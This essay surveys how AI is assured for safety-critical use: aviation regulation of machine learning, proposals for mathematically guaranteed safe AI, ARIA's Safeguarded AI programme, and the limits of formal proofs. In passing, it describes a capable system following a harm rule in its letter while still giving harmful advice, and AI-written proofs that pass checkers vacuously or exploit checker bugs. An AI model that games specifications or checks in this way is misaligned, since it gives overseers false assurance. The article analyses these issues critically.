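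EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, which is more than the joint standard covers. They set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA had yet to publish its responses and was turning to a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to individual domains. EASA may amend regulations on subjects ranging from aircrew and controllers' licences to aerodromes and ground handling.

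In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue of its concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where the human may be elsewhere or absent. Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA has already used the earlier papers in certification projects by attaching special conditions to each project.

### One product at a time in America

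The FAA published its roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The agency wants applicants to work within the existing system wherever they can, start with low-risk uses and keep responsibility with the people who design the AI. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Only learned AI is eligible for early approvals.

Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show compliance in a document called an issue paper. Collins obtained one for a function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that would need far more computing power. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the function is rated D, meaning its failure could have only a minor effect. Collins described the network, its operational domain, the training data and the test results, and the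 FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance, but did not approve a finished product.

Level D was a sensible place to start because, as Cofer notes, the existing rules at this level treat software largely as a black box. They require tests against the software's requirements but little examination of its internals, so a neural network can already meet most of them.

### A good process and an unknown failure rate

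The main objection to this approach is that following a process shows how a system was built but not how often it will fail. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar concern, that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to disturbed inputs and how completely the data cover its domain, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

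Defenders of the process can point to conventional avionics software, which has a very good safety record although nobody measured its failure rate in advance either. Nobody has established that the process produced that record. Even if it did, there is reason to doubt that it would work as well for machine learning, because learning assurance keeps the planning, records and independent checks but loses much of the tracing that lets reviewers of ordinary software find a mistake and fix it at its source.

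Learning assurance requires more measurement than DO-178C. A developer has to state a level of performance and demonstrate it on independent data, and the committee describes its approach as performance-based. Demonstrating that level does not establish that it is good enough. NASA researchers who catalogued the possible evidence for learned components left open how much of it would be sufficient at each level of criticality.

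The limit at Level C greatly weakens the objection. The FAA's guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without such a failure would support a claim that the rate is that low, and 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate them in a year. So at Levels C and D, operators can find out in reasonable time whether the process achieved the required failure rate, provided that they record failures and don't change the network in the meantime. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to support the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures, so at Level A operators would have to trust that the process had worked.

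Some engineers think small networks could still qualify at Level A, the highest level of criticality. Cofer suggested in 2023 that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could do so if formal proof or extremely dense testing showed that it had no unintended behaviour. This is harder for networks that process camera images, because they are huge and their requirements are hard to specify. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies "overarching properties", an approach that focuses more on the product than the process, to a learned system at Level A. The developer must show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system does what was intended, and that anything else it does is harmless.

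## Proposals to build AI with a mathematical safety guarantee

Aviation regulators are keeping learned systems away from the most critical functions, where nobody could measure the failure rate in time. Some researchers think mathematical guarantees could make AI acceptable even there. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantified safety guarantee, and that testing alone cannot provide a strong enough one. The co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

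### Three parts of a guarantee

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both, and produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it breaks it.

The closed-loop analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype already had this form. Its world model was a set of equations for two aircraft in flight, its specification ruled out near mid-air collisions, and its verifier searched backwards from every possible collision. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for AI that deals with people, power grids and diseases. The verifier could check each output before it takes effect, so verification would not require explaining how the AI works.

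They grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantified guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
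| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks define some terms | Automated attacks guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
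| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

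Only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 give what Dalrymple and colleagues call strong guarantees. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of its users.

Even a Level 10 proof holds only in the world model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6 per cent for an hour and 92 per cent for a day, but practically zero for a year. The system might still be safe for a year, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof would no longer be evidence of it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for limited periods. They also suggest monitoring whether the world still matches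 the model, and handing control to a simpler backup if it does not.

### Screening orders for DNA

One proposed example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

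The same paper mentions a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could give it a list of forbidden sequences and prove that its software never passes a match to the hardware. That would be a Level 3 specification with a Level 9 verifier. The proof would have to cover the software and the machine but not the human body. The proof would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list, whereas the full version would need a model that can recognise danger in sequences nobody has studied.

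### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme's three planned parts were mathematical tools, specialised machine learning and applications. ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in the first call for proposals. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

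In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a machine learning team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved this work's £18 million budget to the tools.

The programme has also changed its approach to the gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier project by the American defence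 research agency DARPA, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's document sets out goals and open questions, not finished systems. The new direction is sensible but a retreat from the original aim, because a verified firewall would protect a power grid from attackers, including AI ones, without showing that any AI is safe to run the grid.

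Tegmark favours replacing some neural networks with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a program that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote the network's method in Python. The researchers then proved that the method adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He calls this a toy example.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

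Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out failures caused by bugs in the program, but it could not show that the rover would land safely or that its transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software.

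Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

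One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since a synthesiser can refuse known pathogens without simulating anybody. That is true of the forbidden list, but the paper's full example requires a model of disease. A guarantee also does not always require a precise prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include a range of human behaviour and have the verifier prove safety for all of it. For example, a car that can stop for a pedestrian moving in any direction at running speed does not need a theory of why people cross roads. But the wider the range, the less the system may do, and a chatbot that had to be safe whatever its readers did with its answers could hardly say anything.

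Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument seems weak, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to rule out all of them. The AI's own model might also be unreadable to people. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

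Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued in reply to Dickson in the essay's comments that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter gave a counterexample from software, where no physics is involved. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule that out, a proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. Omohundro replied that the main aim was to protect infrastructure, for instance by proving that a given class of attackers cannot extract a cryptographic key. That goal is much more achievable because it requires a model of one system and its attackers instead of everything an AI might affect.

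Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect model. A buyer who receives a synthesiser and a proof can check the proof by computer, but can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine they received. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is difficult to specify. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to include those facts. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system starts looking for ways to follow the rule as written while still giving harmful advice.

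One partial answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned part. The lift maker can require that the door never push on anything with more than a stated force, even though it cannot define a child in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about driverless cars, where engineers can define a collision more easily than correct recognition of every object. This does not help with the chatbot, because its purpose is open-ended.

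### Bugs in software with a proof

Proofs have achieved a lot in conventional software, a simpler setting where programmers write both the code and the specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of common bugs.

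seL4's developers also publish the assumptions behind the proof. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof for ARM processors assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that the hardware works as described and that no device writes to memory where it shouldn't. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiled program too, which removes that assumption. Still, the developers write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

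Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to agree about shared data even if some of them crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right, and all three systems had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

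| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and searched for protocol bugs in particular. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification seems to have worked very well where the developers applied it. The 16 bugs they did find came from false assumptions about everything outside the verified parts, and most were in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of those parts. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the unverified code sent messages in a way that could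 lose or duplicate them, so a user could see the reply to a message but not the message. The researchers built tests for these edges that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification has remained rare because proofs take much expert labour. AI is now removing that obstacle. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. A version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. Anthropic had already produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

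No person will read 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof depends on the checker. Like the verifiers for neural networks, proof checkers have bugs. Trail of Bits found one that made Lean display as checked a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof. According to Lean (2026), a person working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the first. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed the second. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

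Several teams have written independent kernels, so a user can check the same proof with more than one. This would catch most accidental errors. It protects less well against a proof deliberately written to exploit faults, because the Lean project reports that the discoverer of the second fault could exploit both it and a separate bug in an independent checker at once. Even so, a kernel is a small program that many people are trying to break, and these faults do not look like the main weakness of machine-checked proofs.

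### AI that writes code and proves it

AI can also write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of specifications and usually five attempts at each. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. They succeeded on 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 27 per cent in Lean. On the simpler task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

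By 2026, a team of ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression program, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes what happened when another AI attacked the program with 105 million test inputs. The AI found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017.

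The theorem about zlib also shows that a true statement may require little of the software. A pair of programs that only copied their input would satisfy it without compressing anything. The agents also proved other properties and ran zlib's tests, but a buyer who saw only that theorem could not tell whether the software compressed data.

### Verified against what?

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this kind of gap occurs. They reproduced an earlier system that has a language model write Dafny code, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of those had a proof tied to a named definition of the right answer.

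That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a program can include a good requirement without naming a definition. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs included no requirement about their results. For these, the verifier had shown little more than that the program would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list. The 99.1 per cent verification rate is therefore not the share of programs shown to be correct. The example in the model's prompt also had no requirement about results, so the model was following its instructions.

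The researchers' system rejects any program whose proof is not tied to a named definition, but the definition can still be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the definition requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. On two sets of problems in Rust, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the system's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests.

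A verified program that passes its tests can still have a faulty specification, so the researchers checked whether the specifications of 1,316 such programs accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs passed this and the remaining checks. That is 7.8 per cent of all attempts on those problems, compared with published results of 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 per cent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough because the three systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair mistakes.

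A specification can also define the correct answer but omit other things users need, such as limits on running time and memory. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, had an AI write verified solutions to 100 programming contest problems of medium difficulty. It succeeded on 52, but when the researchers translated these into Python and ran them, only six passed. No wrong answers were recorded, but 44 programs were too slow and two used too much memory.

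### What cheap proofs would solve

Making proofs easier to produce mainly improves the verifier. That could help a great deal where people can write a good specification. It would become practical for developers to verify startup code, network code and archive readers, where most of the remaining bugs in verified systems have turned up. They could also use code from an AI they do not trust, because a proof is just as easy to check whoever wrote it.

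AI helps less with the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to help here too, by criticising draft specifications or finding cases in which two of them disagree. That seems plausible, since an AI could show a person an example like the program that always returns 0. But someone still has to recognise that the example is wrong, which is easy for a list of numbers and hard for medical advice. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is spending part of its money on tools that help people audit them.

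For this reason, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software written by AI but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. In the DNA example, AI might soon make it easy to prove that a synthesiser's software refuses every sequence on a list. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and an inspector would have to confirm that the machine runs the software the proof covers.
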